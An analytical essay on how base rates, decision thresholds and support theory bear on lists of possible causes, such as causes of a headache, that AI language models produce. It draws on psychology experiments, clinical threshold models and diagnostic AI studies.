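# Base rates and rare possibilities in lists generated by AI models

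## Base rates and what a list of possibilities leaves out

People now ask language models, which are programs trained to continue text, open questions they once took to a doctor or a colleague, such as what could explain a symptom, what might happen next year, or what could go wrong with a plan. The answer is usually a list, and how useful that list is depends a good deal on base rates. The base rate of something is how common it is in the relevant population before anyone considers the details of a case. For a disease, the base rate is its prevalence or incidence.

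Suppose someone asks "what could cause my headache?" and the model lists tension headache, migraine, dehydration, lack of sleep, caffeine withdrawal, sinus infection, carbon monoxide poisoning and brain tumour. Each of these can cause a headache, but the list gives only their names and an order, so the reader can't tell from it that tension headaches are common and brain tumours are rare. It also doesn't show how many headaches have a cause that isn't on the list. A bare list, like this one, names possibilities without giving their probabilities. A weighted list gives a probability for each item and one for the remainder, which is everything the list doesn't name.

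A model may not list possibilities in order of frequency, so their order can't reliably stand in for the missing weights. The model produces its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It uses the question and the text so far to compute a probability for every token that could come next; the software selects one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until the answer ends. A high probability for "migraine" means that the word is a likely continuation of the text, not that the reader probably has a migraine. The two can differ because people may write constantly about a disease that few people get.

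Even word frequency is a poor guide to what models name first. *The One-Word Census* (2026) collected one-word answers from 105 models in categories such as vegetables. The models' favourite answer was also the most common word in general use, among the answers they gave, in only 14 of 96 categories. "Potato" is a more common word than "carrot", yet it made up only 4 of 828 vegetable answers. *Many Solutions, One Answer* (2026) asked models to list every solution to puzzles with several correct ones, and 70 to 80% of the lists began with the solution that a particular search procedure would reach first. Both experiments show that an answer can come first for reasons other than frequency. Neither involved diseases, so they don't show that medical lists come out in the wrong order.

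### Bayes' rule and two diseases

Working out how much weight an item deserves requires the likelihood as well as the base rate. The likelihood is the probability that someone with the disease has these symptoms. It is easy to confuse with the posterior probability, which is the probability that someone with these symptoms has the disease, and is what the patient wants to know. "Nine in ten people with this disease have these symptoms" can be true when "nine in ten people with these symptoms have this disease" is far from true.

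Bayes' rule connects them. Its most convenient form here compares two candidates by their odds, the ratio of one probability to the other:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

For diseases A and B and symptoms S, this is

P(A given S) / P(B given S) = [P(A) / P(B)] × [P(S given A) / P(S given B)]

We can compare a rare disease A that fits the symptoms very well with a common disease B that fits them badly by counting people in a population of one million.

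| | Disease A | Disease B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 50 |
| People with the disease | 100 | 20,000 |
| Share of them with the symptoms | 90% | 10% |
| People with the disease and the symptoms | 90 | 2,000 |

Disease B is about 22 times as probable as disease A (2,000 against 90). Bayes' rule gives the same result, because prior odds of 1 to 200 multiplied by a likelihood ratio of 9 to 1 make 9 to 200. A fits the symptoms nine times better, but B is 200 times as common. A would be as probable as B only if B caused the symptoms in fewer than one in 200 of the people who have it.

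The ratio of 22 still does not give the probability of either disease. If A and B were the only possible causes, and nobody had both, A would have a probability of about 4% and B about 96%. If another 8,000 people in the million had the same symptoms for other reasons, A would fall to 0.9% and B to about 20%, with the other causes making up the remaining 79%. The ratio between A and B would stay the same. A list that said only "B, A" would be in the right order in both cases, but a reader could not tell from it whether B's probability was 96% or 20%.

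### The classic experiments and the dispute over them

Base rate neglect is the habit of giving the base rate too little weight compared with how well the particulars fit. In the example, it would mean settling on A. Much of the evidence for it goes back to *On the Psychology of Prediction* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1973). The two psychologists wrote a character sketch of a student called Tom W., who was bright and orderly, had little sympathy for other people, and was given to corny puns and flashes of science-fiction imagination. One group of 69 people, who never saw the sketch, estimated the share of American graduate students in each of nine fields. A second group of 65 ranked the fields by how closely Tom resembled the typical student in each. A third group, 114 psychology graduate students, ranked them by how likely Tom was to be studying each one.

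The likelihood ranking nearly matched the resemblance ranking (a correlation of 0.97) and was negatively correlated with the estimated base rates (−0.65). More than 95% of the psychology students thought computer science was likelier than humanities and education, though the first group had estimated that 7% of students were in computer science and 20% in humanities and education. The psychology students knew that the sketch was based on projective personality tests, and their median guess was that predictions from such tests are right only 23% of the time. Participants in a companion study also ranked the fields for a student they knew nothing about, and those rankings did follow the base rates (0.74).

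A second experiment gave participants the base rate as a number. They read five short descriptions, supposedly drawn at random from a file of 100, and gave the probability that each person was an engineer. Of the participants, 85 were told that the file held 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and the other 86 were told the reverse. By Bayes' rule, the odds on "engineer" should be (70/30) ÷ (30/70), or 5.44, times as high in the second group, whatever the descriptions reveal, because the likelihood ratio is the same for both groups and cancels out. If the first group says 50%, the second should say about 84%. The actual averages were 50% and 55%. When asked about a person with no description, the same participants correctly answered 30% and 70%. But for "Dick", a well-liked, able man of 30 whose description has no bearing on either profession, the median answer in both groups was 50%, which was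 less accurate than their answers with no description.

Kahneman and Tversky explained this by representativeness, which means that people judge how probable an outcome is by how well the case resembles it. That resemblance doesn't depend on how common the outcome is. In an example reprinted in Kahneman, Slovic and Tversky's *Judgment under Uncertainty*, "Steve" is shy and tidy, so he seems like a librarian no matter how many farmers there are.

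The main objection is that people do use base rates when these seem relevant or come in a form they can work with. Gigerenzer (1991), in *How to Make Cognitive Illusions Disappear*, pointed out that the stated base rate applies only if the case was drawn at random from that population, and the experimenters had made up their descriptions. Patients are not a random sample either, because they seek care when something is wrong. A disease's frequency in a whole country differs from its frequency among people whose headache was bad enough to ask about, and a probability beside an item in a list of causes has to start from one or the other.

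Gigerenzer, Hell and Blank (1988), in *Presentation and Content*, had tested the point on 97 students. Some were only told that the descriptions were a random sample, while others drew each description from an urn themselves. Every sheet in a given urn carried the same description, which the students could not see. Judgments in the 30% and 70% conditions differed by 9.8 points among students who were only told about the sampling and by 17.3 among those who drew the descriptions, where Bayes' rule called for about 28. When the problem was instead to predict a soccer result from a team's record and the half-time score, answers were indistinguishable from those given by Bayes' rule. Gigerenzer also collected the replications that used the description of Dick. When it was the first or only description people saw, the gap between the 30% and 70% groups was 24 to 37 points out of a possible 40.

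The wording of a problem also affects how well people use base rates. In a well-known example, people are asked how likely it is that someone who tests positive for a disease is ill, if the disease affects 1 person in 1,000 and the test wrongly flags 5% of healthy people. The answer is about 2%, because in every 1,000 people there is one true case and about 50 false alarms. Almost half of 60 students and staff at Harvard Medical School answered 95%. Gigerenzer reports a later experiment with Stanford undergraduates, in which 12% answered this version correctly and 76% answered correctly when everything was described as counts of people. After reviewing the whole literature, Koehler (1996) concluded in *The base rate fallacy reconsidered* that people almost always use base rates, but that how much they use them depends on the structure of the task and how it presents the information.

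In their reply, *On the Reality of Cognitive Illusions*, Kahneman and Tversky (1996) conceded that stated base rates are "generally underweighted but not ignored", but rejected the claim that the effect disappears. Even in the urn experiment, judgments of all six descriptions missed the Bayesian answer by 6.6 to 15.5 points in the direction that representativeness predicts. They also cited a study in which people diagnosed 250 imaginary patients with immediate feedback. Participants saw the common disease three times as often as the rare one, but still estimated how often patients with a given symptom had each disease as if the two were equally common.

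Later work mostly supports this middle position. Counts help less than the Stanford result suggests. *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies* (Weber, Binder and Krauss, 2018) takes its title from a meta-analysis in which three quarters of participants failed even when given counts. However, the average may describe hardly anyone. *On the generality and cognitive basis of base-rate neglect* (Stengard, Juslin and colleagues, 2022) modelled participants individually and found two clusters, people who almost entirely ignored the base rate and people who almost entirely accounted for it.

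The dispute over how well people use base rates matters less for a bare list than its intensity suggests. Gigerenzer and Koehler find that people use base rates well under conditions that include counts, experience of the frequencies, and some sign that the base rates are relevant. A bare list provides none of these. It most resembles the Tom W. experiment, in which students guessed a stranger's field of study from a description and a list of fields, without any figures. That part of the evidence has also held up best, though the students' task is quite different from that of a patient reading a list of possible causes of a headache. The claim that merely naming an outcome makes it seem more probable is separate, and comes from a psychological account called support theory.

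### Inclusion, rank and probability

Someone who says "It shouldn't have said brain tumour" may mean that brain tumour shouldn't be on the list at all, that it is ranked too high, or that the reader came away thinking it more likely than it is. People who argue over such lists often have different complaints in mind.

Whether to include an item depends on more than its probability. A one-in-ten-thousand cause may deserve a line if missing it would be fatal and a cheap test would find it. The action threshold, the probability above which testing or treating is worth its cost and harm, can be very low. Items can also be ranked in at least two sensible ways. Sorting by probability puts the most likely cause first, while sorting by urgency might put a less likely one first, and readers can't tell from a bare list which order the writer used. A writer who states probabilities has less freedom,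 because observed frequencies can show them to be wrong.

A list can include the right diseases but get their order or probabilities wrong. "A, B" includes both diseases but puts the less likely one first, while "B 55%, A 45%" has the right order but absurd probabilities. Assessors of clinical reasoning already mark inclusion and order separately. The five-point scale in *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026) gives the lowest mark to a differential diagnosis (the list of conditions that could explain a patient's findings) that misses a critical condition despite the evidence, and the next lowest to one that includes a relevant condition but gets the priorities substantially wrong. The rubric also requires assessors to judge a list by what was known when it was written, so B was the right disease to put first even for the occasional patient who turns out to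 have A.

*Aletheia* (2026) is a diagnostic aid for clinics with few resources. Its developers found the order of its suggestions more reliable than the size of its probabilities, which were least accurate for the most critical conditions. They therefore show clinicians a ranking, a severity label and a proportional bar instead of a prominent number. This is reasonable, although clinicians will probably still read a bar twice as long as its neighbour as "twice as likely".

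### Calibration and coherence

Probabilities must be calibrated and coherent. Calibrated probabilities match observed frequencies, so about one in twenty of all the conditions given 5% should turn out to be present. Coherent probabilities obey the laws of probability, so if a headache has exactly one cause, the figures for the named causes and for "something else" must add up to 100%.

Probabilities are easy to make coherent, but coherent probabilities can still be poor. *DDX-TRACE* (2026), a benchmark of diagnosis by models that read both images and text, rescales each model's four probabilities so that they sum to 1. Several models still gave substantial probability to clinically unacceptable diagnoses, even when a plausible one was on their list. This rescaling also leaves no probability for diagnoses missing from the list. *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026) included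 cases where the correct diagnosis was not among the options. In six of nine test conditions, the system still chose one of the listed diseases with a probability of at least 0.90. Calibration alone is not enough either. A model that ignored the symptoms and gave every headache patient the same base rates would be well calibrated across the whole group, but useless for diagnosing any one patient.

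Some theorists reject calibration as a standard for single cases. The statistician Bruno de Finetti held that experience can never prove a person's probability for one event right or wrong, so we can only demand consistency. Gigerenzer used this argument to defend ordinary people who are right about 80% of the time when they say they are 100% sure of an answer. The position is philosophically respectable, but it is little help to someone deciding whether to go to hospital with a headache, who needs 5% to reflect how often such headaches turn out to be serious.

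Researchers commonly measure calibration with the expected calibration error. They sort answers into bins by stated confidence, compare the confidence in each bin with the share of correct answers, and average the gaps. The best possible score is zero, and Aletheia's was 0.275. *Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (2026) uses ten bins of equal width, a common choice that is poorly suited to rare possibilities because everything below 10% lands in the same bin. A model could swap its one-in-twenty items with its one-in-ten-thousand items without changing the score. Many evaluations, including DDX-TRACE's calibration plots, use only the probability of the top item, which is seldom the rare one. To check a claim of one in ten thousand directly, researchers would need tens of thousands of similar cases to see the event even a few times.

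## The case for listing rare possibilities

Emergency physicians teach students to list dangerous diseases even when something else is much more likely. *Developing a Case-Specific Differential Diagnosis* (2008), a chapter for medical students from the Society for Academic Emergency Medicine, tells them to include every likely diagnosis and every potentially life-threatening one, however uncommon. Doctors call the dangerous ones "must not miss" diagnoses. In one of the chapter's examples, a 71-year-old man with pain in his right flank probably has a kidney stone, but the most important condition to consider is an abdominal aortic aneurysm, a bulge in the body's main artery that can burst and kill him. In another, a 45-year-old man comes in during winter with nausea and a headache that is worse in the morning and eases through the day. A doctor who blames a minor illness could miss carbon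 monoxide poisoning. By this rule, a list of causes of headache should include carbon monoxide, even though it causes few headaches.

### Expected harm and the action threshold

The reasoning behind the rule is that a disease belongs on the list if ignoring it would do enough harm on average, and that depends on the stakes as well as the probability. In the 1970s the physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer worked out how probable a disease has to be before a doctor should act on it. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, set out the derivation. Let p be the probability that the patient has the disease, B the net benefit of treating someone who has it, and H the net harm of treating someone who doesn't. With no further test available, treatment is the better choice when

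p × B > (1 − p) × H, which means p > H / (B + H)

If the benefit of treatment is 99 times the harm, the threshold for treating is a 1% chance of disease. A doctor who follows this rule will rightly treat many people who turn out not to have the disease.

Pauker and Kassirer extended the idea to tests in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980). Below a "testing" threshold the doctor should neither test nor treat, above a "test-treatment" threshold the doctor should treat without testing, and in between the doctor should test and use the result to decide whether to treat. The testing threshold is the one that matters for a list of rare possibilities. In the simplest case, the test makes no mistakes. Suppose its downsides (money, discomfort or anything else) total 1 unit, and catching the disease gains 500 units on the same scale. If p is the probability of the disease, testing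 is worthwhile when p × 500 is more than 1, so the threshold is 1/500, or 0.2%. Testing for a disease with a probability of 0.5% is worthwhile because it gains 2.5 units on average, which is more than the 1 unit of downsides. At a probability of 0.05%, the average gain is only 0.25 units, so testing isn't worthwhile.

Real tests make mistakes. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the test detects, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the test correctly clears. De Rooij, Lynen and colleagues (2023), in *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB*, give the formula for a fallible test that costs nothing. Adding the cost of the test, c, makes it

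threshold = [c + (1 − specificity) × H] / [sensitivity × B + (1 − specificity) × H]

where H is now the harm of a false alarm. Suppose the test has 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, and a false alarm costs 10 units. The threshold rises from 0.2% to 0.33%, and the 0.5% disease still qualifies. If a false alarm costs 50 units, because it leads to surgery, say, the threshold is 0.77% and the same disease no longer does.

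Doctors test for conditions they think are unlikely. Kline, Courtney and colleagues (2008), in *Prospective multicenter evaluation of the pulmonary embolism rule-out criteria*, followed 8,138 emergency patients whose doctors had ordered a test for a blood clot in the lungs. The researchers used Pauker and Kassirer's method to set the threshold for testing at a probability of about 2%. For 80% of the patients, the doctor thought another diagnosis was more likely, so a list limited to the most likely diagnosis would have left out the clot. Within 45 days, a clot in the lungs or deep veins was found in 6.9% of all patients and in 3.0% of those whose doctors had put the probability below 15%. Among 1,666 patients whose doctors had little suspicion of a clot and who had none of eight warning signs, only 1.0% had a clot or died. Because this was below the threshold, the researchers proposed not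 testing such patients.

The threshold depends on the patient as well as the disease. De Rooij and colleagues describe a study in which clinicians decided whether to test or treat imaginary HIV patients for tuberculosis. Their choices implied that they would treat an unstable inpatient for possible tuberculosis outside the brain at a probability of 3.4%, but a stable one only at about 80%. Doctors' thresholds also tend to be higher than those the formula gives. For one form of tuberculosis the calculated treatment threshold is around 2 to 3%, while most physicians say they wouldn't treat below 20 to 50%. This gap could mean that doctors dismiss unlikely diseases too readily, which would support the case for long lists. It could also mean that doctors feel worse about harm they cause than about harm they fail to prevent, which the simple formula leaves out.

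A disease that is too improbable to test for can still be worth listing if there is an easy, informative question to ask about it. Suppose carbon monoxide poisoning has a probability of 0.05%, too low to justify a test that costs 1 unit. Asking "does anyone else at home have a headache?" costs 0.01 units. If 80% of people with the poisoning and 5% of everyone else would say yes, a yes raises the probability to about 0.8%, well above the 0.2% threshold for testing. Asking everyone and testing only those who say yes gains about 0.14 units per person after costs.

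### Rare diseases taken together

Rare disease specialists make a different argument, that each rare disease affects few people but there are thousands of them, so together they affect many. Nguengang Wakap, Lambert and colleagues (2019), in *Estimating cumulative point prevalence of rare diseases*, added up the prevalence of 3,585 diseases in Orphanet, a European database, counting a disease as rare if it affects no more than 5 in 10,000 people. They estimated that 3.5 to 5.9% of the world's population, or 263 to 446 million people, have a rare disease at any time. The true share is probably higher, because they left out rare cancers and infections, and many other diseases had no usable figures. *The estimated burden of rare diseases in South Africa using Orphanet* gives 4.8% for that country, but it uses the same database, so it provides little independent confirmation.

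In the 2019 analysis, 390 diseases account for more than 98% of the patients, while about 85% of the diseases affect fewer than one person in a million. The argument therefore supports listing a few hundred of the less rare diseases much better than it supports listing the thousands of others. The joint figure also counts everyone living with a rare disease, including people who already know they have it and people whose disease doesn't cause headaches, so it isn't the probability that a rare disease explains a particular headache.

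The delays and misdiagnoses these patients face are the more persuasive part of the case. Faye, Crocione and colleagues (2024), in *Time to diagnosis and determinants of diagnostic delays*, surveyed 6,507 patients and relatives in 41 European countries. Confirmed diagnosis came an average of 4.7 years after the first symptoms, with about five months passing before patients saw a health professional and 4.3 years after. Half waited at least nine months, and a quarter waited five years or more. Almost three quarters reported at least one misdiagnosis, which in this survey included doctors dismissing their symptoms or calling them psychological. Many respondents were recruited through patient organisations and Facebook, which may have attracted people with bad experiences. The survey also left out everyone who was still undiagnosed. Delays look longer in Brazil, where *Rare diseases in Brazil*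 reports a mean of 6.2 years and a median of 2.9 years among 5,984 patients.

Supporters of long lists say this delay occurs partly because nobody thinks of the disease. In its chapter, SAEM warns students that they will miss any disease they fail to consider, and people also tend to underestimate the probability of whatever a list doesn't name. Some evidence suggests that awareness helps. In France, the typical delay for adults with primary hyperoxaluria, an inherited disease that damages the kidneys, was 29.8 years in a group of patients from 2015–2019 and 8 years in a group from 2020–2024. *Increased awareness around an ultra-rare disease can improve diagnosis delays* attributes the difference to greater awareness, though a comparison of two groups can't rule out other changes, such as easier genetic testing. Naming a disease also doesn't help a patient who can't get the test. In the European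 survey, 23% said health professionals had been reluctant to order genetic tests or hadn't known enough to do so.

Developers of diagnostic software make the same argument. Schumacher, Naik and Kannan (2025), in *Rare Disease Differential Diagnosis with Large Language Models at Scale*, trained a small model to suggest up to five rare diseases from a conversation between doctor and patient. A larger model, GPT-4o, then combined these suggestions with its own list. On simulated conversations, the share of five-item lists containing the correct rare disease rose from 56.8% to 74.4%. The share with that disease in first place rose only from 28.7% to 33.1%, which the developers accept because they think a common disease should often come first, with the rare one listed for the doctor to consider. However, every simulated patient had a rare disease, so these results don't measure how often the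 system would suggest one to a patient with a common illness.

### What machine lists find

The best-known evidence that a model's list can help doctors comes from *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models* (McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2025). The researchers tested AMIE, a version of Google's PaLM 2 language model further trained on medical questions, conversations and records. They used 302 cases from a *New England Journal of Medicine* series in which Massachusetts General Hospital presents a difficult patient and an expert reasons towards a diagnosis, and they removed the expert's discussion and the answer. When they tested AMIE alone, they asked it for the ten most likely diagnoses and told it to "try to cover many unique possibilities".

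Twenty internal medicine physicians diagnosed a set of cases, with two physicians assigned to each. Both first wrote a list of three to ten diagnoses without help. One of them, chosen at random, then revised the list using internet search and other standard resources, while the other could also use AMIE. A specialist who had read the full case, including the answer, judged all the lists.

| | Correct diagnosis first | Correct diagnosis in the first ten |
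|---|---|---|
| AMIE alone | 29.2% | 59.1% |
| Clinicians without help | 15.9% | 33.6% |
| Clinicians with search | 24.3% | 44.4% |
| Clinicians with AMIE | 25.2% | 51.7% |

McDuff and colleagues also give 36.1% as the top-ten score of clinicians without help, but this matches the starting score of the search arm alone. Clinicians added the correct diagnosis in 37 cases and dropped it in 12 after using search, and added it in 73 and dropped it in 11 after using AMIE. Working backwards from the final scores, the search arm started at 36.1% and the AMIE arm at 31.1%, for an average of 33.6%. AMIE therefore raised the score by about 20 points and search by about 8, a larger difference than the final scores suggest, although the AMIE arm also had more room to improve. Clinicians with AMIE still did worse than AMIE alone, which means they sometimes left out a correct suggestion.

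Clinicians put the correct diagnosis first about equally often with AMIE (25.2%) and with search (24.3%), but they had it somewhere in their list more often with AMIE. Supporters of long lists would hope for this result. An earlier version of the paper, *Towards Accurate Differential Diagnosis with Large Language Models* (McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2023), quotes a clinician who said AMIE brought up diagnoses that might not be the final answer but "would be important to think about".

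The measure favours breadth, though. Top-k accuracy is the share of cases in which the correct diagnosis appears anywhere among the first k items, so a top-ten score gives full credit to a list with nine wrong items above the right one. Adding a diagnosis to a list of nine can never lower the score, and may raise it, even if the new diagnosis has a probability of one in a million. AMIE always had ten chances, while the clinicians' unaided lists had a median of six items. McDuff and colleagues tested whether length explained AMIE's lead by cutting its list in each case to the length of the clinician's. AMIE still scored 59.4%, so length doesn't explain the lead. (That is 0.3 points above the score for the full lists, presumably because of a different marking method, since a shortened list can't beat the full one under the same marking.)

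The specialists also rated how appropriate each list was, which could have exposed padding. AMIE averaged 4.34 out of 5, against 3.74 for clinicians without help. But the journal had published these cases because they were hard. The 2023 version calls them "zebras" rather than "horses", medical slang for rare and common diagnoses. A list full of unusual diseases is appropriate for such patients but could be a poor answer for someone with an ordinary headache. The study shows that a model can supply good candidates when there is already reason to suspect something unusual, but it doesn't measure the harm from wrong candidates when there is no such reason.

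### The cost of ten tests

The threshold model applies to one disease at a time, and critics can object that a long list leads to many tests. Even if ten diseases each deserve a test on their own, the tests together might produce so many false alarms that the patient is worse off. We can check this with the earlier figures. Each disease has a probability of 0.5%, and each test has 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity. Each test subtracts 1 unit of benefit, a false alarm subtracts 10, and catching a disease adds 500. Suppose also that nobody has more than one of the diseases and that the tests' errors are independent.

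For 1,000 patients, the ten tests have these results:

| | Number | Units gained or lost |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | 10,000 | −10,000 |
| Diseases caught | 45 | +22,500 |
| Diseases missed | 5 | 0 |
| False alarms | about 498 | −4,975 |
| Total | | +7,525 |

The chance that a healthy patient gets at least one false alarm from ten tests is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, compared with 5% for a single test. There are about 11 false alarms for every disease caught. Testing still produces a net gain of about 7.5 units per patient, ten times the gain from testing for one of the diseases. As long as gains and losses add up, ten tests that are each worthwhile are also worthwhile together. Testing breaks even when a patient loses about 25 units from each false alarm, whether there is one test or ten.

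The objection has more force when the burden of each test depends on the others. A tenth blood test may be trivial, but a tenth scan adds to the patient's radiation exposure, and a patient may dread a third false alarm after two others. A clinic with time for three tests can't do ten, even if each seems worthwhile on its own. SAEM's chapter concedes that ruling out the worst case can lead to extensive workups and excessive use of resources. It adds that doctors who work this way often diagnose less common, noncritical diseases late or not at all, so the "must not miss" rule can work against some of the patients whom rare disease specialists want to help.

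The calculation also depends on accurate probabilities. If each of the ten diseases had a probability of 0.05% instead of 0.5%, even perfect tests would cost 10 units per patient and gain only 2.5. A reader who wanted to apply the threshold to a list without probabilities would have to find them elsewhere.

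## The case that naming a rare possibility inflates it

Critics of long lists argue that readers who must estimate probabilities themselves tend to overestimate rare diseases, because a rare disease seems more probable once somebody has named it. They cite a theory of how people judge probabilities and experiments with doctors, medical students and the general public.

### Support theory

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler (not the Koehler who reviewed the base rate literature) proposed the theory in *Support Theory* (1994). In standard probability theory, probabilities belong to events, so two descriptions of the same event must have the same probability. They proposed that people assign probabilities to descriptions instead. Dying of "heart disease, cancer or another natural cause" is the same event as dying of "a natural cause", but people give the first description a higher probability. Psychologists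 call naming an event's particular cases "unpacking" the event.

Koehler, Brenner and Tversky (1997), in *The Enhancement Effect in Probability Judgment*, set out the mathematics. Each description A has a support, s(A), which is the strength of the evidence a person sees for it. That evidence may be a real frequency or only an impression, such as how typical the case looks. When either A or B must be true, but not both, the judged probability of A is

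P(A, B) = s(A) / [s(A) + s(B)]

The theory's other rule concerns an event H made up of two separate cases, H₁ and H₂, as homicide is made up of homicide by an acquaintance and homicide by a stranger:

s(H) ≤ s(H₁ or H₂) ≤ s(H₁) + s(H₂)

An event receives at least as much support when its specific cases are listed as when it is described only by its general name. If the cases are judged separately, their combined support is at least as high as the support for the list.

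Suppose a man with a headache sees 6 units of support for tension headache and 2 for "something else". He gives tension headache a probability of 6/8, or 75%. If the alternative instead reads "migraine, sinus infection, brain tumour or something else", he may see 4 units of support for it, and the probability he gives tension headache falls to 6/10, or 60%, even though his headache is the same.

Koehler and colleagues describe two ways this can happen. The longer description may remind people of possibilities they had overlooked, or it may draw their attention to ones they already had in mind. A reminder can correct a mistake, but if the man had already considered a brain tumour, paying more attention to it gives him no reason to think it more likely.

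The same rules predict that people who judge several possibilities one at a time will give probabilities that add up to more than 100%. Suppose there are four possibilities with equal support, and people give "any of the others" only half the total support that the other three would get separately. Each possibility then gets 1/(1 + 1.5), or 40%, for a total of 160%. With only two possibilities, the alternative is a single possibility whose support isn't discounted, so the total is 100%.

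Koehler and colleagues told 115 Stanford students and staff that a student was majoring in one of four social sciences and had taken a particular course, then asked them to estimate the probability of each major. For 108 participants, the estimates totaled more than 100%. Totals were higher for courses related to all four subjects, such as statistics, than for courses with little connection to any of them, such as French literature. The researchers attribute this to people thinking less about the other possibilities when the evidence for one is strong. If this carries over to medicine, a vague symptom such as a headache, which fits almost everything on a long list, would inflate the probability estimates more than a distinctive symptom would.

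### Four studies with doctors and medical students

Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, tested the theory on medical judgments. In their first study, 59 junior doctors at Stanford read about a 22-year-old actress who had 12 hours of pain in her lower right abdomen and whose last period was four weeks earlier. Half gave probabilities for gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The other half had the same list with three more diagnoses: appendicitis, pyelonephritis (a kidney infection) and pelvic inflammatory disease. The researchers told everyone that the patient had only one condition and that the answers should total 100%.

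| | Short list | Long list |
|---|---|---|
| Gastroenteritis | 31% | 16% |
| Ectopic pregnancy (what is left of 100%) | 19% | 15% |
| Everything else | 50% | 69% |

"Everything else" means "none of the above" in the short list, and the three extra diagnoses plus "none of the above" in the long one. Both cover the same diseases, but the doctors who saw three of them named gave them 19 percentage points more. Most of those points came from gastroenteritis, which lost about half its probability. However, the three extra diagnoses weren't rare, and appendicitis is an obvious candidate for this kind of pain, so the doctors with the long list may well have been closer to the truth.

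In the second study, 52 experienced physicians at Tel Aviv University read about a 67-year-old retired farmer admitted to hospital with a heart attack, and each estimated the probability of one of four outcomes. The averages were 14% for dying in hospital, 26% for surviving the admission but dying within a year, 55% for living between one and ten years, and 69% for living longer than that. Exactly one of the four had to happen, so the probabilities should add up to 100%, but the averages add up to 164%, and all four were higher than the frequencies in the medical literature. This result is harder to explain as a useful reminder, because no physician could have forgotten that a patient might live for five years. Redelmeier and colleagues attribute it to attention.

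The researchers tested whether people overestimate the probability of any outcome they are asked about. They gave the farmer's case to 149 medical students in Toronto, asking half for the probability that he would survive his stay in hospital and half for the probability that he would die during it. The averages were 78% and 21%, which total 99%. If being asked about an outcome were enough to inflate its estimated probability, this total should also have been well above 100%.

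In the fourth study, another 148 Toronto students read about a patient and made a decision about her care. She was a 43-year-old journalist with a fever, a headache and tender skin over her sinuses, and she took steroids to control lupus, an autoimmune disease. One version of the case ended with a statement that many diagnoses were possible, "including sinusitis". The other version named sinusitis and four serious conditions: inflamed blood vessels in the brain, lupus affecting the brain, an infection inside the skull, and bleeding around the brain. Of the students who read the first version, 20% recommended a CT scan of the head, compared with 32% of those who read the second.

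Of the four studies, this is the closest to someone reading a model's list of possible causes, because the students saw a bare list with frightening conditions beside an ordinary one and then decided what to do. But the result is fragile. If each group had 74 students, the difference is only about nine people. Redelmeier and colleagues report that it is statistically significant (p < 0.05), but a standard two-sided comparison of the percentages gives a p-value of about 0.09, so chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in eleven. They may have used a one-sided test, or recorded answers in more detail than yes or no.

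The extra scans also weren't clearly a mistake. Steroids weaken the immune system, so an infection inside this patient's skull was a reasonable worry. The study shows that a list can change what future doctors recommend, but it doesn't show whether their recommendations get worse.

### Whether a mention is evidence

The main objection to these studies is that people may reasonably treat a mention as information. A student might conclude that "lupus cerebritis" is worth taking seriously because someone chose to write it in a case description. Redelmeier and colleagues accept that this may contribute, but give three reasons why it can't be the whole explanation. Treating a mention as information would have inflated both answers in the survive-or-die study. The physicians in Tel Aviv knew that colleagues were judging other outcomes, so they had no reason to see theirs as special. The effect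 also appears in non-medical experiments where people know that chance decided what they were asked about. In one, people took the last digit of their phone number and estimated the percentage of couples with that many children. The estimates for the different digits still added up to more than 100%.

The first reason is weaker than it looks. *The Binary Additivity of Subjective Probability Does not Indicate the Binary Complementarity* (2000) points out that dividing a 100-point scale between two possibilities draws attention to the second one. The scale itself could therefore produce totals near 100%, and people might still favour the possibility they were asked about when they aren't using numbers. In *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, Idson, Krantz and colleagues found totals both above and below 100% with only two possibilities, which support theory doesn't allow.

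None of the three reasons applies to the scan study, in which the students did not know why the four serious conditions were included. Someone reading a model's list is in the same position. If an item is listed because it is dangerous, but the reader reasonably assumes it is listed because it is likely, the reader will overestimate its probability.

The four studies appear to have no published direct replication, and related experiments give mixed results. For *Cognition in the woods*, Hill (2012) interviewed 32 people trained to plan searches for lost hikers and hunters. They estimated the probabilities that a missing deer hunter was inside or outside a marked search area. Half then considered five ways he could have left the area, and their average estimate of the probability that he was outside rose from 19% to 22%. The other half considered five sections of the search area, and their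 average estimate fell from 16% to 14%. Only 11 of the 32 showed the effect, and experience didn't seem to protect against it.

Leblanc (1996) found no such effect in novice diagnosticians, whose belief in a diagnosis didn't fall when the researchers suggested alternatives. Wisniewski and co-authors found that naming atypical cases could lower people's estimates of an event's probability. But Leblanc also found that novices who had a diagnosis in mind reported seeing more of its features than those who didn't, however strongly they believed in the diagnosis. Naming a disease could therefore still matter, because a patient who has just read about it might likewise notice symptoms that seem to fit.

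### Fault trees

Engineers met a version of this problem before support theory existed, in fault trees, which are diagrams that sort the things that could go wrong with a system into branches. *Fault trees* (1978), by Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein, reports experiments with a tree for a car that won't start. Its branches were the battery, the starting system, the ignition, the fuel system, other engine problems, vandalism and "all other problems". Participants imagined 100 cases of a car not starting and divided them among the branches. Some saw the full tree, and others saw a tree with three branches missing.

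If people with the full tree put 40 cases in those three branches, people with the shorter tree should add about 40 to "all other problems". They added far fewer, and the researchers concluded that people were "quite insensitive" to what was missing. In *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, people who knew more about the subject made smaller errors when branches were missing, but they still didn't adjust fully.

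Fault trees can also be used to test the objection that a mention is evidence. People might give "all other problems" a low share because they trust the designer of a tree to include every important cause. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, varied how credible the tree's cover story was and found that credibility explained none of the underestimate. People underestimated the share mainly because the missing causes didn't come to mind, and also because they were sometimes unsure which branch a cause belonged to. This is better evidence against the objection than the survive-or-die study, at least for "all other problems".

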